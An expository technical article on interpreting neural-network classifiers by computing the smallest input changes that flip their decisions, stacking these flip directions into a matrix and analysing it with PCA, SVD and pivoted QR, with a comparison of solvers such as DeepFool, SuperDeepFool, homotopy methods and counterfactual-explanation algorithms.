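# Finding a classifier's dominant features by aggregating the smallest input changes that flip its decisions

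## Flip directions and what stacking them can show

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing something, such as a loan application or a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks make accurate classifiers, but a trained network may contain millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them which input features its decisions depend on. One group of methods looks for these features by changing the inputs. For each of many inputs, the analyst computes the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision. The analyst then stacks these changes as rows of a matrix and uses linear algebra to extract the few directions that account for most of them. These directions summarize what the classifier is sensitive to across the dataset.

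### Scores, boundaries and flips

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest. With two classes, and scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ that sum to one, the decision depends only on whether $z_1$ is above or below ½. If the scores vary continuously with the input, the inputs assigned to each class meet along a surface where the scores tie, called the decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, named the points on it flip points. With more than two classes, a flip point between two of them is an input at which their scores are equal and every other score is lower.

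For a given input $x$, the closest flip point $\hat{x}^c$ solves an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_1(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The double bars denote a distance measure suited to the data, usually Euclidean distance. Some problems need further constraints, such as limits on pixel values. The smallest distance is unique, but more than one point may attain it. For example, all points on a circular boundary are equally close to an input at its centre. The flip direction is the vector $\hat{x}^c - x$ from the input to its closest flip point, without rescaling to unit length.

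Flip points are deliberately placed on the decision boundary, not beyond it. In 2018, Wachter and colleagues had defined the closest counterfactual in terms of inputs that receive a different decision. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) object that with continuous scores no closest such input exists, because for any point past the boundary there is another slightly nearer the original input. The objection is mathematically correct, but in practice a tiny step across the boundary from a flip point is usually enough to change the decision.

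A small invented example helps to fix the terms. Suppose a lender's classifier uses two features, yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

$$g(x) = 3 \times \text{income} - 4 \times \text{debt} - 50.$$

An S-shaped function turns $g$ into the approval score $z_1$, which equals ½ where $g$ is zero, so the lender approves when $g$ is positive. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, for whom $g = -40$. Changing only one feature, the applicant would need 13.3 more income or 10 less debt to reverse the decision. The closest flip point changes both, with 4.8 more income and 6.4 less debt, and is a Euclidean distance of 8 away. The flip direction is therefore (4.8, −6.4). Yousefzadeh calls the two single-feature solutions constrained flip points, the nearest points on the boundary when only chosen features may change.

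### The same change as advice and as attack

The applicant can read the vector (4.8, −6.4) as advice on how much more to earn and how much less to owe to get the loan approved. A dishonest broker can use it to misstate the two figures on the form. Researchers who study how to give such advice call the altered input a counterfactual, and they often require it to be realistic as well as close to the original. In work on manipulation, the change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it need not mean anything to a human reader.

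*Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats finding counterfactual explanations and finding adversarial examples as the same optimisation problem, which is to minimise the distance between the original input and one that the network places in another class. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared popular algorithms of the two kinds, found conditions under which they are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

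The optimisation alone therefore can't distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes them by their relation to the true label and by how close the changed input must stay to the original. The true label matters in the broker's case because the applicant's real finances have not changed, so if the refusal was correct, the approval is a mistake. A review, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), adds that adversarial work often aims far past the boundary, where the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. At a flip point, the classifier has no such confidence because the classes are tied.

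An analyst's aim does not determine which of the two they will get. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary wanted to explain a network they had trained to tell ships from aeroplanes, but for one misclassified ship, the closest flip point was an image whose differences from the original are hard to detect by eye. Such a change is nearly useless to a person as advice, though it accurately shows where the network's boundary lies. A matrix of flips can hold these changes as readily as changes in income, but it is difficult to name the resulting direction.

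### From one flip to a matrix

In *Debugging Trained Machine Learning Models Using Flip Points*, O'Leary and Yousefzadeh (2019) trained a network on credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a public challenge, each labelled a good or bad risk. The closest flip point to the first record, a bad risk, differed from it appreciably in five features. The average age of the person's accounts rose from 84 months to 105.6, and the measure of revolving debt fell from 33 to 19.4, which is roughly what a loan officer would expect. But the number of months since the last missed payment also fell, from 2 to 0.6, as if a more recent missed payment made someone a better risk.

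A single flip cannot show whether that is particular to this record or general to the network. If distance is Euclidean, the boundary is smooth and the search has no other constraints, the flip direction is perpendicular to the boundary at the closest flip point. If the line met the boundary at a slant, some neighbouring boundary point would be nearer. One flip therefore gives the boundary's tilt at only one place, and a curved boundary tilts differently elsewhere. Flips for many records provide broader evidence, and on the FICO data the main direction among flips from bad to good again reduces the number of months since the last missed payment.

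To compare flips systematically, the analyst builds the flip matrix $F$, with one flip direction per row and one input feature per column. Take two more applicants to the invented lender. One has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, gets approval, and would lose it after a change of (−3.6, 4.8). The other has an income of 20 and a debt of 15, gets a refusal, and needs a change of (6, −8). With the first applicant on top, the matrix is

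$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4.8 & -6.4 \\ -3.6 & 4.8 \\ 6 & -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A summary of the rows should capture the lines along which the flips lie, regardless of which way each flip points. Averaging the rows works badly because flips in opposite directions cancel. The average here is (2.4, −3.2), shorter than any of the three rows, because the approved applicant's flip points the opposite way from the other two. In a dataset with as many approvals as refusals, the average could be zero even if every flip lay along the same line.

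Principal component analysis (PCA) does nearly this. Picture each row of $F$ as a point in a space with one axis per feature. PCA finds the straight line through the middle of the cloud along which the points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th row and $\bar{r}$ the average row, the first component is

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big( (r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v \big)^2 .$$

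This is the direction of length one along which the squared deviations from the average have the largest sum. Subtracting $\bar{r}$ is called centring. Each component has one coefficient per input feature, called the feature's loading, and a large loading means that the feature changes a lot along that direction.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of layers:

$$F = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^{\top} .$$

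In each layer, $v_k$ is a direction in feature space, $u_k$ lists how far and which way each example goes along it, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the layer's overall size. The $u_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. The layers come in decreasing order of size, and the number with a size above zero is the rank of the matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows. PCA amounts to the SVD of the centred matrix, so it measures each flip from the average flip, whereas the SVD without centring measures each flip from zero, meaning no change.

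Both methods add up squares, so an input far from the boundary affects the result more than one close to it. In the small matrix above, the row of length 10 contributes 100 to the total of 200, while the row of length 6 contributes only 36.

### The linear case

The invented lender's classifier is linear: $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with weight vector $w = (3, -4)$ and offset $b = -50$. Its boundary is a straight line, or in more dimensions a flat hyperplane, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest flip for such a classifier in closed form:

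$$r(x) = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

Each flip lies along $w$ and depends on the applicant only through $g(x)$, which sets its length and which way it points along that line. Every row of $F$ is therefore a multiple of $w$, so the matrix has rank one. For the three applicants, the SVD has one nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, with direction (0.6, −0.8), which is (3, −4) divided by its length. The SVD doesn't fix the sign, so (−0.6, 0.8) is equally valid. Centring changes the rows' lengths but keeps them on the same line, unless all the flips are identical, in which case every row becomes zero.

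An analyst who could not see inside the model would learn from three flips that debt counts against an applicant four thirds as much as income counts in favour. The component alone would not reveal the offset of −50 or the overall size of the weights.

Even here, the result depends on the distance measure and the number of classes. If the analyst measures a change by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length, the formula in *DeepFool* for that case moves every feature by the same amount, each in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The first applicant's flip becomes 5.7 more income and 5.7 less debt, and the single component shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. In a linear classifier with several classes, each flip is parallel to the difference between two classes' weight vectors, so with $c$ classes the rank can reach $c - 1$ without any curve in the boundary.

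Curvature in the boundary adds further directions. Lee and Landgrebe (1993), in *Feature Extraction Based On Decision Boundaries*, give two-dimensional examples of the two extremes. They took the unit vectors perpendicular to the boundary, called normals, and averaged each normal's outer product with itself over the boundary. When two bell-shaped classes have different centres and the same spread, the boundary is a straight line and the averaged matrix has rank one. Its one direction classifies as accurately as both features together. When the classes share a centre and differ in spread, the boundary is a circle, the normals point equally in every direction, and the matrix is half the identity. No direction dominates, so any ranking of components would be arbitrary. Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases, and finding where requires computation.

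### Three starting points

Lee and Landgrebe, electrical engineers at Purdue University, wanted to know how few features a classifier needs to keep its accuracy, and proved that this number equals the rank of their matrix. A later paper, *SVM Decision Boundary Based Discriminative Subspace Induction*, credits them with originating decision boundary analysis. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a similar matrix while studying adversarial attacks in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They stacked the smallest adversarial perturbations of many photographs, each scaled to length one, and found that the singular values decayed much faster than those of random vectors. They gave this as part of the reason a single faint pattern can fool an image classifier on most photographs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's 2019 paper kept the lengths of the flips and used the matrix to explain the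 model; Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation*, then addressed how to compute flip points. The three lines of work appear to have developed largely independently, since neither *Universal adversarial perturbations* nor Yousefzadeh's auditing paper cites Lee and Landgrebe.

### A procedure for auditing a group

The auditing paper also lays out the whole task as a procedure, for checking how a model treats a group of people or an entire dataset. It starts from a trained model and a data matrix $D$ with one person per row. It relies in several places on pivoted QR decomposition, a factorisation that reorders the columns of a matrix so that redundant ones end up last. In outline, the auditor's eight steps are these:

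1. Apply pivoted QR to $D$ to find redundant features, and consider training a new model without them.
2. Compute the closest flip point, or a constrained one, for every row of $D$, and collect the results in a matrix $B$.
3. Form the flip matrix $F = B - D$ for the correctly classified people, and again for the misclassified ones.
4. Apply pivoted QR to $F$ to find the features with the most and least influence on the flips.
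5. Check whether $F$ is close to rank deficient, meaning that the flips occupy fewer dimensions than there are features, and trace the cause to columns that are all zero or that depend on one another.
6. Compute the principal components of $F$ to find what the flips have in common.
7. Count how often each feature changes between people and their flip points.
8. Take a two-valued feature that ought not to matter, such as gender in a loan model, reverse it for everyone and classify them again. Where the decision stays the same, compute the mean change in distance to the boundary, which should be small. Where it changes, apply pivoted QR or PCA to the flip directions.

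Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's measurements support the split in step 3. On a breast cancer dataset, the test cases their network misclassified were on average 0.022 from the closest flip point, compared with 0.103 for those it classified correctly. Because PCA weights each direction by its squared length, a mistake at the average distance would carry about a twentieth of the weight of a correct case, so the mistakes would have little effect on the results from a joint matrix.

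Steps 4 and 6 look alike but produce different kinds of output. Pivoted QR selects individual columns, each corresponding to a named feature, while a principal component is a mixture of features. Their results can differ. For flips from bad to good risk on the FICO data, the three features that pivoted QR ranks highest include none of the four that Yousefzadeh singles out in the first component.

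Most of the computing happens within step 2, and the steps don't specify some choices that affect the answer, such as whether to centre $F$ before step 6. More seriously, the procedure has no step for testing a component. Step 8 comes closest, since it alters the data and looks at the new decisions, but it concerns a feature that the auditor chose beforehand. The auditor could test a component by moving fresh inputs along it to see whether their decisions change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already run a similar test on their image classifier in 2016.

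## Computing the smallest flip for each example

Each row of the flip matrix is the solution to an optimisation problem, so errors in solving it affect the components computed from the matrix. For a neural network, no practical method guarantees the exact solution, so the analyst has to know what errors each method makes.

### The problem and its constraints

With two classes, the only constraint is that the scores tie. With more classes, suppose the classifier assigns $x$ to class $i$ and the analyst wants to know how it could become class $j$. The closest flip point between the two classes solves

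$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i(x') = z_j(x') \ \text{ and } \ z_i(x') \ge z_k(x') \ \text{ for every other class } k.$$

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary originally made the inequality strict, but then there may be no minimum, because the nearest tie can lie exactly where three classes meet. Their later paper, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), requires only that no other score be greater.

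For a classifier with $c$ classes, each input requires solving $c-1$ of these problems, and the solution nearest the input is the closest flip overall. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied a network trained on handwritten digits that classified an image of an 8 as a 3 with a score of 98%. They found that the image's flip point towards 8 was 0.16 away, compared with 0.56 for 5 and 2.16 for 4.

Tabular data needs further constraints. For the Adult Income dataset, census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000, they scaled each numerical feature to run from 0 to 100 and kept the search within that range. They used one-hot encoding for categorical features such as occupation, replacing each with a set of 0-or-1 features, one per category, and required exactly one in each set to be 1. For one high earner, the computed flip point raised capital gains from 0 to 625, lowered capital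 losses from 1,902 to 1,862 and cut the working week from 60 hours to 59.8. It also changed the person's race, type of employer and marital status.

The three changes of category account for about 95% of that flip's squared length, though each is small. Changing category alters two features by 1, which under this scaling is the same distance as working 1.7 hours more or less a week. The coding of categories therefore affects how readily race appears in a flip, as do the units chosen for the other features.

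The analyst can also hold some features fixed, which gives a constrained flip point. *GradCFA* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, also lets the user restrict a feature to one direction, so that age can rise but not fall. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) restricts the change to a chosen subspace, so the analyst can search along combinations of features, such as a band of image frequencies.

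### Why an exact flip is perpendicular to the boundary

Let $g(x') = z_i(x') - z_j(x')$, which is zero on the boundary between the two classes. Minimising the Euclidean distance is equivalent to minimising half its square, so the Lagrangian, which combines the objective with the constraint, is

$$L(x', \lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x' - x\|^2 + \lambda\, g(x').$$

At a minimum, the derivative with respect to $x'$ is zero, which gives

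$$x' - x = -\lambda \nabla g(x').$$

The flip direction is therefore a multiple of the gradient of $g$ at the flip point. That gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, because $g$ is zero everywhere on the boundary and so does not change along it. For the invented lender, $\nabla g = (3, -4)$ everywhere and $\lambda = -1.6$, which gives the flip (4.8, −6.4) again.

Dividing an exact flip by its length gives the boundary normal, up to sign, so a matrix of normalised flips contains the same kind of vector that Lee and Landgrebe averaged. This requires Euclidean distance, no other constraints on the flip, and a nonzero gradient of $g$ at the flip point. On a curved boundary, the gradient at $x$ may point in a different direction from this normal.

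The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the boundary is a circle and the input lies inside it, away from the centre, both the nearest and the farthest point of the circle satisfy the condition. A solver can therefore return a flip that is perpendicular to the boundary but much longer than the smallest one.

### When the flip is not a normal

Changing the distance measure changes the direction of the flip, even for a linear classifier. These are the smallest flips for the lender's first applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 20:

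| Distance measure | Change in income | Change in debt | Size of flip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L1: sum of the absolute changes | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| L2: Euclidean length | 4.8 | −6.4 | 8 |
| L∞: largest single change | 5.7 | −5.7 | 5.7 |

Under L1, the smallest flip changes only debt, the feature with the most effect per unit. Every applicant's flip would then lie along the debt axis, and the matrix would not show that the classifier uses income at all. Under L∞, as noted earlier, the flip reflects only the signs of the weights. For norms between these extremes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a formula in which each feature changes in proportion to $|w|^{q-1}$, where $w$ is the feature's weight, $q = p/(p-1)$, and $p$ is the order of the norm. The change is proportional to the weight itself only when $p = 2$.

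The sizes in the table follow from a bound that *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives from Hölder's inequality. When $g$ is linear, the smallest flip has size $|g(x)|/\|\nabla g(x)\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight for L1, the Euclidean length of the weights for L2, and the sum of their absolute values for L∞. With $g(x) = -40$, the three sizes are 40/4, 40/5 and 40/7. For a nonlinear classifier, the formula gives only an estimate.

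Some counterfactual methods, such as *PACE* (2026), instead measure distance by the number of features changed. By that measure, earning 14 more, owing 10 less and owing 15 less are equally small changes for the applicant, so the optimisation problem alone doesn't determine which one the analyst gets. PCA on the resulting rows would partly reflect how the solver breaks ties.

Limits on the features also change the direction of the flip. Suppose another applicant has an income of 10 and a debt of 5, so that $g$ is again −40. The unconstrained flip would take the debt to −1.4. If debt cannot go below zero, the smallest flip adds 6.7 to income and subtracts 5 from debt. Income then changes more than debt, although the classifier still gives debt the greater weight. Each limit that the solution reaches adds a term to the Lagrange condition, so the flip is no longer a multiple of the gradient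 alone.

Enforcing limits on input values matters less for some data than for others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked every flip point they computed for images of ships and aeroplanes and found none that broke the limits on pixel values. However, many applicants have no debt and many census records have no capital gains, so a flip point computed without limits could make these values negative.

With categorical features, the derivative condition does not apply to the whole flip, because a category cannot change by a small amount. If every feature is categorical, there may be no input where the scores tie exactly, in which case the smallest change that flips the decision lands past the boundary.

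### General solvers and the homotopy method

Even with continuous features and Euclidean distance, the problem is nonconvex, so a solver can stop at a flip point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest on the whole boundary. A network's output can also be almost constant over large regions and very steep in others, so the gradient at the input may reveal little about where the boundary lies. However, the input itself is a good starting point for the search.

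The simplest approach is to use standard optimisation software. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used NLopt (a library of algorithms), IPOPT (an interior-point solver) and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox. An interior-point method handles inequality constraints by adding a penalty that grows as the search nears a limit, then gradually weakening the penalty. For categorical features, the solver can be combined with branch and bound, which divides the possible combinations into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better answer than the best found so far.

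Each iteration requires the gradient of the scores with respect to the input, which takes about as much computation as the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights for one training example. On a 2017 MacBook, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed flips in under a second for their image and breast cancer data, and in about five seconds for the Adult data, which has both continuous and categorical features.

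They also designed a homotopy method, which starts from an easier problem and deforms it gradually into the real one. Their networks use an activation function $\text{erf}(c/\sigma)$, where $c$ is the input to a unit, erf is an S-shaped curve, and $\sigma$ sets how gently the curve rises. The method works as follows:

1. Pass $x$ through the network and adjust $\sigma$ in each layer so that no unit's slope is above 1 and no unit sits on the flat ends of the curve.
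2. Change the biases of the last layer as little as possible so that the two classes tie at $x$. In this altered network, $x$ is its own closest flip point.
3. Move the values of $\sigma$ and the biases part of the way back to their trained values, and find the closest flip point to $x$ in the resulting network, starting from the previous solution.
4. Repeat until the network is the original one again. Between one and ten stages worked best.

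In step 1, Yousefzadeh (2019), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, sets

$$\sigma = \max\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}},\ \frac{\|c\|_\infty}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\log\frac{2}{\tau\sqrt{\pi}}}.$$

The slope of $\text{erf}(c/\sigma)$ is largest at zero, where it equals $2/(\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, so the first term caps the slope at 1. The second term keeps $c/\sigma$ within the range where the slope of erf itself is at least $\tau$, a small number between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. If a layer would need an extremely large $\sigma$, the method sets a separate $\sigma$ for each unit. Step 2 is a convex quadratic problem, which standard algorithms solve reliably.

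Yousefzadeh compared the homotopy method with the other solvers on 1,000 test records from the Adult data. For nearly 60% of them, the distances to the flip points were almost the same. For most of the rest, the other solvers' flips were longer, by a factor of up to 7, and for 1.4% of the records those solvers found no flip point. The homotopy method always found one, though in rare cases another solver's was up to 5% closer. It averaged 8.98 seconds per record, compared with 0.33 for the others. At those speeds, the 32,561 training records would take about 81 hours on one such laptop with the homotopy method and 3 hours with the others, although the records are independent and can be processed in parallel.

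PCA maximises a sum of squares, so a flip 7 times too long gets 49 times its proper weight, and it may also point in the wrong direction. The extra time the homotopy method takes can therefore be worthwhile on mixed data like Adult's. For networks with continuous inputs and two classes, the method found much the same flips as the standard packages, so there is little reason to spend the extra time.

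On the network that classifies ships and aeroplanes, the different algorithms almost always converged to the same point, and interior-point methods found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary were therefore confident that they had usually found the closest flip point. This agreement is reasonable evidence, but it is limited because solvers that start from the same input can all converge to the same local minimum. The network also took only 200 wavelet coefficients as input, a compressed description of each image, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note that a smaller input space makes the best solution easier to find.

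### DeepFool and its corrections

The DeepFool algorithm avoids general solvers by using the closed formula for linear classifiers repeatedly. At the current point $x_t$, it replaces $g$ with its tangent and jumps to the nearest place where the tangent is zero:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{g(x_t)}{\|\nabla g(x_t)\|^2}\, \nabla g(x_t).$$

DeepFool changes the input step by step and stops as soon as the decision changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class at every step and moves the input towards the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. On a laptop, one flip took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds for their digit and small-photograph networks. An earlier method, which solved a series of penalised problems, took more than 50 seconds on the slowest of these networks and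 produced slightly larger perturbations.

The DeepFool paper states that its greedy algorithm may not converge to the smallest perturbation. For example, let $g(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$, whose boundary is an ellipse, and start from the point (1, 0.5) inside it. The first step is (0.2, 0.4), which lands outside the ellipse, so the algorithm stops. This flip has length 0.447, while the smallest flip, (0.111, 0.332), has length 0.350. Shortening DeepFool's flip until it ends on the boundary reduces its length to 0.353, which is less than 1% too long, but its direction is still 8 degrees off. Someone measuring only the classifier's robustness could ignore this directional error, but it remains when the flip directions are collected in a matrix.

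*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) attributes the problem to DeepFool's updates not pulling the search back towards the original input. The paper's algorithm biases each step towards that input.

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured both kinds of error on a network that classifies small photographs. An exact flip stops working if it is shortened at all. When they scaled down DeepFool's perturbations, the share that still changed the decision fell sharply only at around 0.9 of full length, so the perturbations typically overshot the boundary. They also shortened each perturbation to end on the boundary and computed the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient there. The cosine would be 1 for an exact flip, but it was lower for many of DeepFool's perturbations.

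Their correction adds a projection. After DeepFool crosses the boundary with a change $r$, the new algorithm keeps only the part of $r$ that lies along the gradient at the endpoint:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot \nabla g(x + r)}{\|\nabla g(x + r)\|^2}\, \nabla g(x + r).$$

If the result falls back inside the original class, the DeepFool steps resume. In the ellipse example, one projection changes (0.2, 0.4) to (0.14, 0.42), which is within a tenth of a degree of the exact direction. Shortening that vector until it just reaches the boundary gives the right length to three decimal places. On real photographs, the median perturbation fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32. Projecting three times after each DeepFool step gave a larger median, 0.14, possibly because repeated projection undoes some of the progress towards the boundary.

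These results count against using plain DeepFool to fill a flip matrix. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* chose it on the grounds that other methods generally find very similar perturbations, but DeepFool's median perturbation is 50% longer than a better algorithm's, which is hard to call similar. The corrected version isn't guaranteed to find the smallest flip either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove two more limited results. The first is that DeepFool's steps reach the boundary if the input starts close enough to it and the gradient is never too small and doesn't change too quickly. The second is that repeated projection leads to a perpendicular direction or shrinks the change to nothing.

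### How far linear estimates mislead

Taking only the first linear step requires even less computation and gives $|g(x)|/\|\nabla g(x)\|$ as an estimate of the distance to the boundary. This estimate assumes that the slope at the input stays constant all the way to the boundary. It is too short if the score changes more slowly further on and too long if the score changes faster, as it does in the ellipse.

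Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared such estimates with their computed flips on the ship and aeroplane images. The estimated distance was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of sometimes 20 or more for images farther away. Following the estimated direction until it met the boundary gave much better distances, averaging 1.06 times the true distance. For 7% of the data, however, the path left the range of valid images before it met the boundary.

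The estimated direction was less reliable. The angle between the gradient at the input and the computed flip tended to grow with distance from the boundary, and so did the smallest angle observed at each distance. PCA gives the most weight to the rows of distant inputs, so a matrix of linear estimates would be least accurate in the rows that most affect the result. This evidence comes from one network with smooth activation functions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite findings that the boundaries of leading image networks have little average curvature near the data, so the errors may be smaller on those networks.

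Common adversarial attacks that maximise the score of a wrong class within a fixed distance are also unsuitable. With a limit of 0.5, one such attack flipped an image from ship to aeroplane at a distance of 0.494, although the image's closest flip point was 0.178 away. The directions from the image to these two points differed by 12.7 degrees. Another image was 2.14 from the boundary, so an attack with the same limit could not have flipped it.

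### Flips that must also be plausible

Many counterfactual methods deliberately accept a longer change. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem as

$$\min_{x'} \ \text{loss}\big(f(x'), y^{+}\big) + \lambda\, \text{reg}(x'),$$

where $y^+$ is the desired class, the first term measures how far the classifier's output is from it, and the second penalises unwanted properties such as distance or implausibility. Most methods solve this by gradient descent. With the common cross-entropy loss, the first term keeps falling beyond the boundary, so where the search ends depends on $\lambda$, and the endpoint is generally not a tie.

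Methods differ in how they define plausibility. *GradCFA* measures the distance from the changed input to its nearest neighbours in the data. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) fits a density model to the data and penalises any counterfactual less likely than the median training example, with an L1 term to keep the change small. *PACE* searches only a region that satisfies domain rules.

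de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, treat plausibility as a condition that a change must meet. Their algorithm divides each feature's possible changes into a grid and builds up combinations one feature at a time. It rejects a result if an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that detects unusual records, marks it as an outlier. It also abandons a partial combination early in any of four cases:

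- a solution it has already found is at least as good on every measure of distance;
- the combination changes too many features;
- no way of completing it would make it plausible;
- an estimate of the highest score still reachable falls below the threshold for a favourable decision.

The last estimate relies on SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from individual features.

De Oliveira and colleagues measured how much larger the input changes become when they must be plausible by comparing P2CE with MAPOCAM, an earlier grid search without the outlier test. For 50 people from the Adult data and a logistic regression classifier, the share of outliers among the solutions fell from 16% with MAPOCAM to 2% with P2CE, and the average distance rose from 0.138 to 0.171. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, the share fell only from 8% to 6%, with almost no increase in distance, and on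 a German one neither method produced any outliers. With 50 people, each percentage point is half a person, so only the Adult result shows a clear effect.

For someone who wants advice, a change that is a quarter longer but possible is better. In one example from the Adult dataset, a rival method proposed working 97 hours a week, while P2CE proposed working 52 hours and being married. But a plausible flip depends on the data as well as the classifier, because the outlier test can push it away from the direction normal to the decision boundary. If two features rise together in the data, they may also rise together in the flips, even when the classifier uses only one of them. Components computed from a matrix of these flips therefore describe plausible ways to change the decision rather than the classifier's own sensitivity.

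The grid adds its own errors because a solution can be only as close as the spacing allows. De Oliveira and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in the SHAP values may cause the search to abandon good branches. In the same Adult example, one solution changed only whether the person had a degree and whether they were married. Its score was 0.54, past the threshold of 0.5, because neither feature can change partially.

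### Choosing a method and checking its output

The reported costs come from different machines, networks and datasets, so they give only a rough idea of speed:

| Method | What supports the result | Reported cost per example |
|---|---|---|
| General solvers | Usually a local minimum; the solution can respect limits and categories | 0.33 seconds on Adult |
| Homotopy | No proof of a global minimum, but a flip point for all 1,000 records tested | 8.98 seconds on Adult |
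| DeepFool | Reaches the boundary under smoothness conditions; often too long and at a slant | 0.05 to 1.1 seconds on small images |
| SuperDeepFool | Closer to perpendicular and shorter; no proof of a global minimum | 32 gradients against DeepFool's 14 |
| P2CE | Best plausible solution on its grid, apart from errors in the SHAP estimate | 0.5 to 9.3 seconds with three distance measures |

When the matrix is meant to describe the classifier, general solvers are a sensible default for continuous data, and SuperDeepFool is a sensible choice for large image networks. The homotopy method suits mixed data where the solvers disagree or fail. With any method, the analyst can test the rows before decomposing the matrix.

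At the endpoint, the two classes' scores should be equal within a small tolerance, and no third class should score higher. A slightly longer step should change the decision, while a slightly shorter one should keep the original. Testing the longer step also catches a rare false solution in which the two scores meet but don't cross. If the flip is too long, the analyst can correct its length by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between a point that keeps the original decision and one that changes it.

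With Euclidean distance, the analyst can then compute the absolute cosine between the flip and the gradient of $g$ at the endpoint, which should be close to 1. If some features have reached their limits or are held fixed, the cosine should be computed over only the features that were free to move. A low cosine means the solver stopped early or the analyst overlooked a constraint. Even when the cosine is high, there may be a closer flip elsewhere, as the circle example showed.

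The analyst can look for closer flips by restarting the search from several places, including random points near the input and examples from the other class. The line from an input to any example with a different decision must cross a boundary, so bisection along it gives an upper limit on the distance to the closest flip. If a solver's flip is longer than that limit, the solver has missed a closer one. Running a second solver on a random sample of inputs gives an estimate of how often the first solver misses closer flips.

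The analyst should also record the inputs for which no flip was found, because they may differ systematically from the rest. For example, they may lie far from the boundary or in regions where the network's output is flat. In Yousefzadeh's test, the standard solvers found no flip for 1.4% of the records.

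## Choosing the examples, units and centring of the matrix

The same flips can give different components depending on which of them go into the matrix and how the analyst adjusts its rows and columns. The analyst has to choose the units before running the solver, because they change the flips. The other choices come afterwards, so the analyst can compare several versions of the matrix without rerunning the solver.

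### Which flips to put together

A matrix with a row for every example describes the classifier over the whole dataset, and the most common kinds of example influence it most. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also propose applying the analysis to subsets of the data or to a single input. For a single input, each row is the change from that input to a different point on the decision boundary, which gives information about the boundary's shape around that input.

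With two classes, the simplest way to split the flips is by the direction in which the decision changes. Yousefzadeh plotted the flips of the FICO credit network along their first two principal components. Flips from bad risk to good formed one cone, and flips from good to bad formed another pointing exactly the opposite way. If the analyst pools the two groups, opposite flips cancel in the average row, as they did for the lender's applicants. How much they cancel depends on the mix of people in the data. If all the flips had the same length and lay along one line, and a share $p$ of them went one way, the average would be $2p - 1$ times that length, or 0.8 times for a 90–10 split.

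The SVD without centring avoids this problem, because reversing the sign of a row doesn't change the directions it finds. But pooling the two sets of flips is still only safe if they mirror each other in every feature. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh found that gender did not meet this condition in a network that predicts credit card default. About 0.5% of people had a different gender from their flip point. Among them, changes from female to male were five times as common as the reverse, both in flips towards default and in flips away from it.

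Suppose, for simplicity, that every flip in one direction changes the input by (1, 0.2) and every flip in the other changes it by (−1, 0.2), where the second feature is gender. If one matrix pools equal numbers of each, its first component is (1, 0), which has no loading on gender. Centring that matrix removes gender, because gender changes by the same amount in every row. If each direction has its own uncentred matrix, gender appears in the first component of both.

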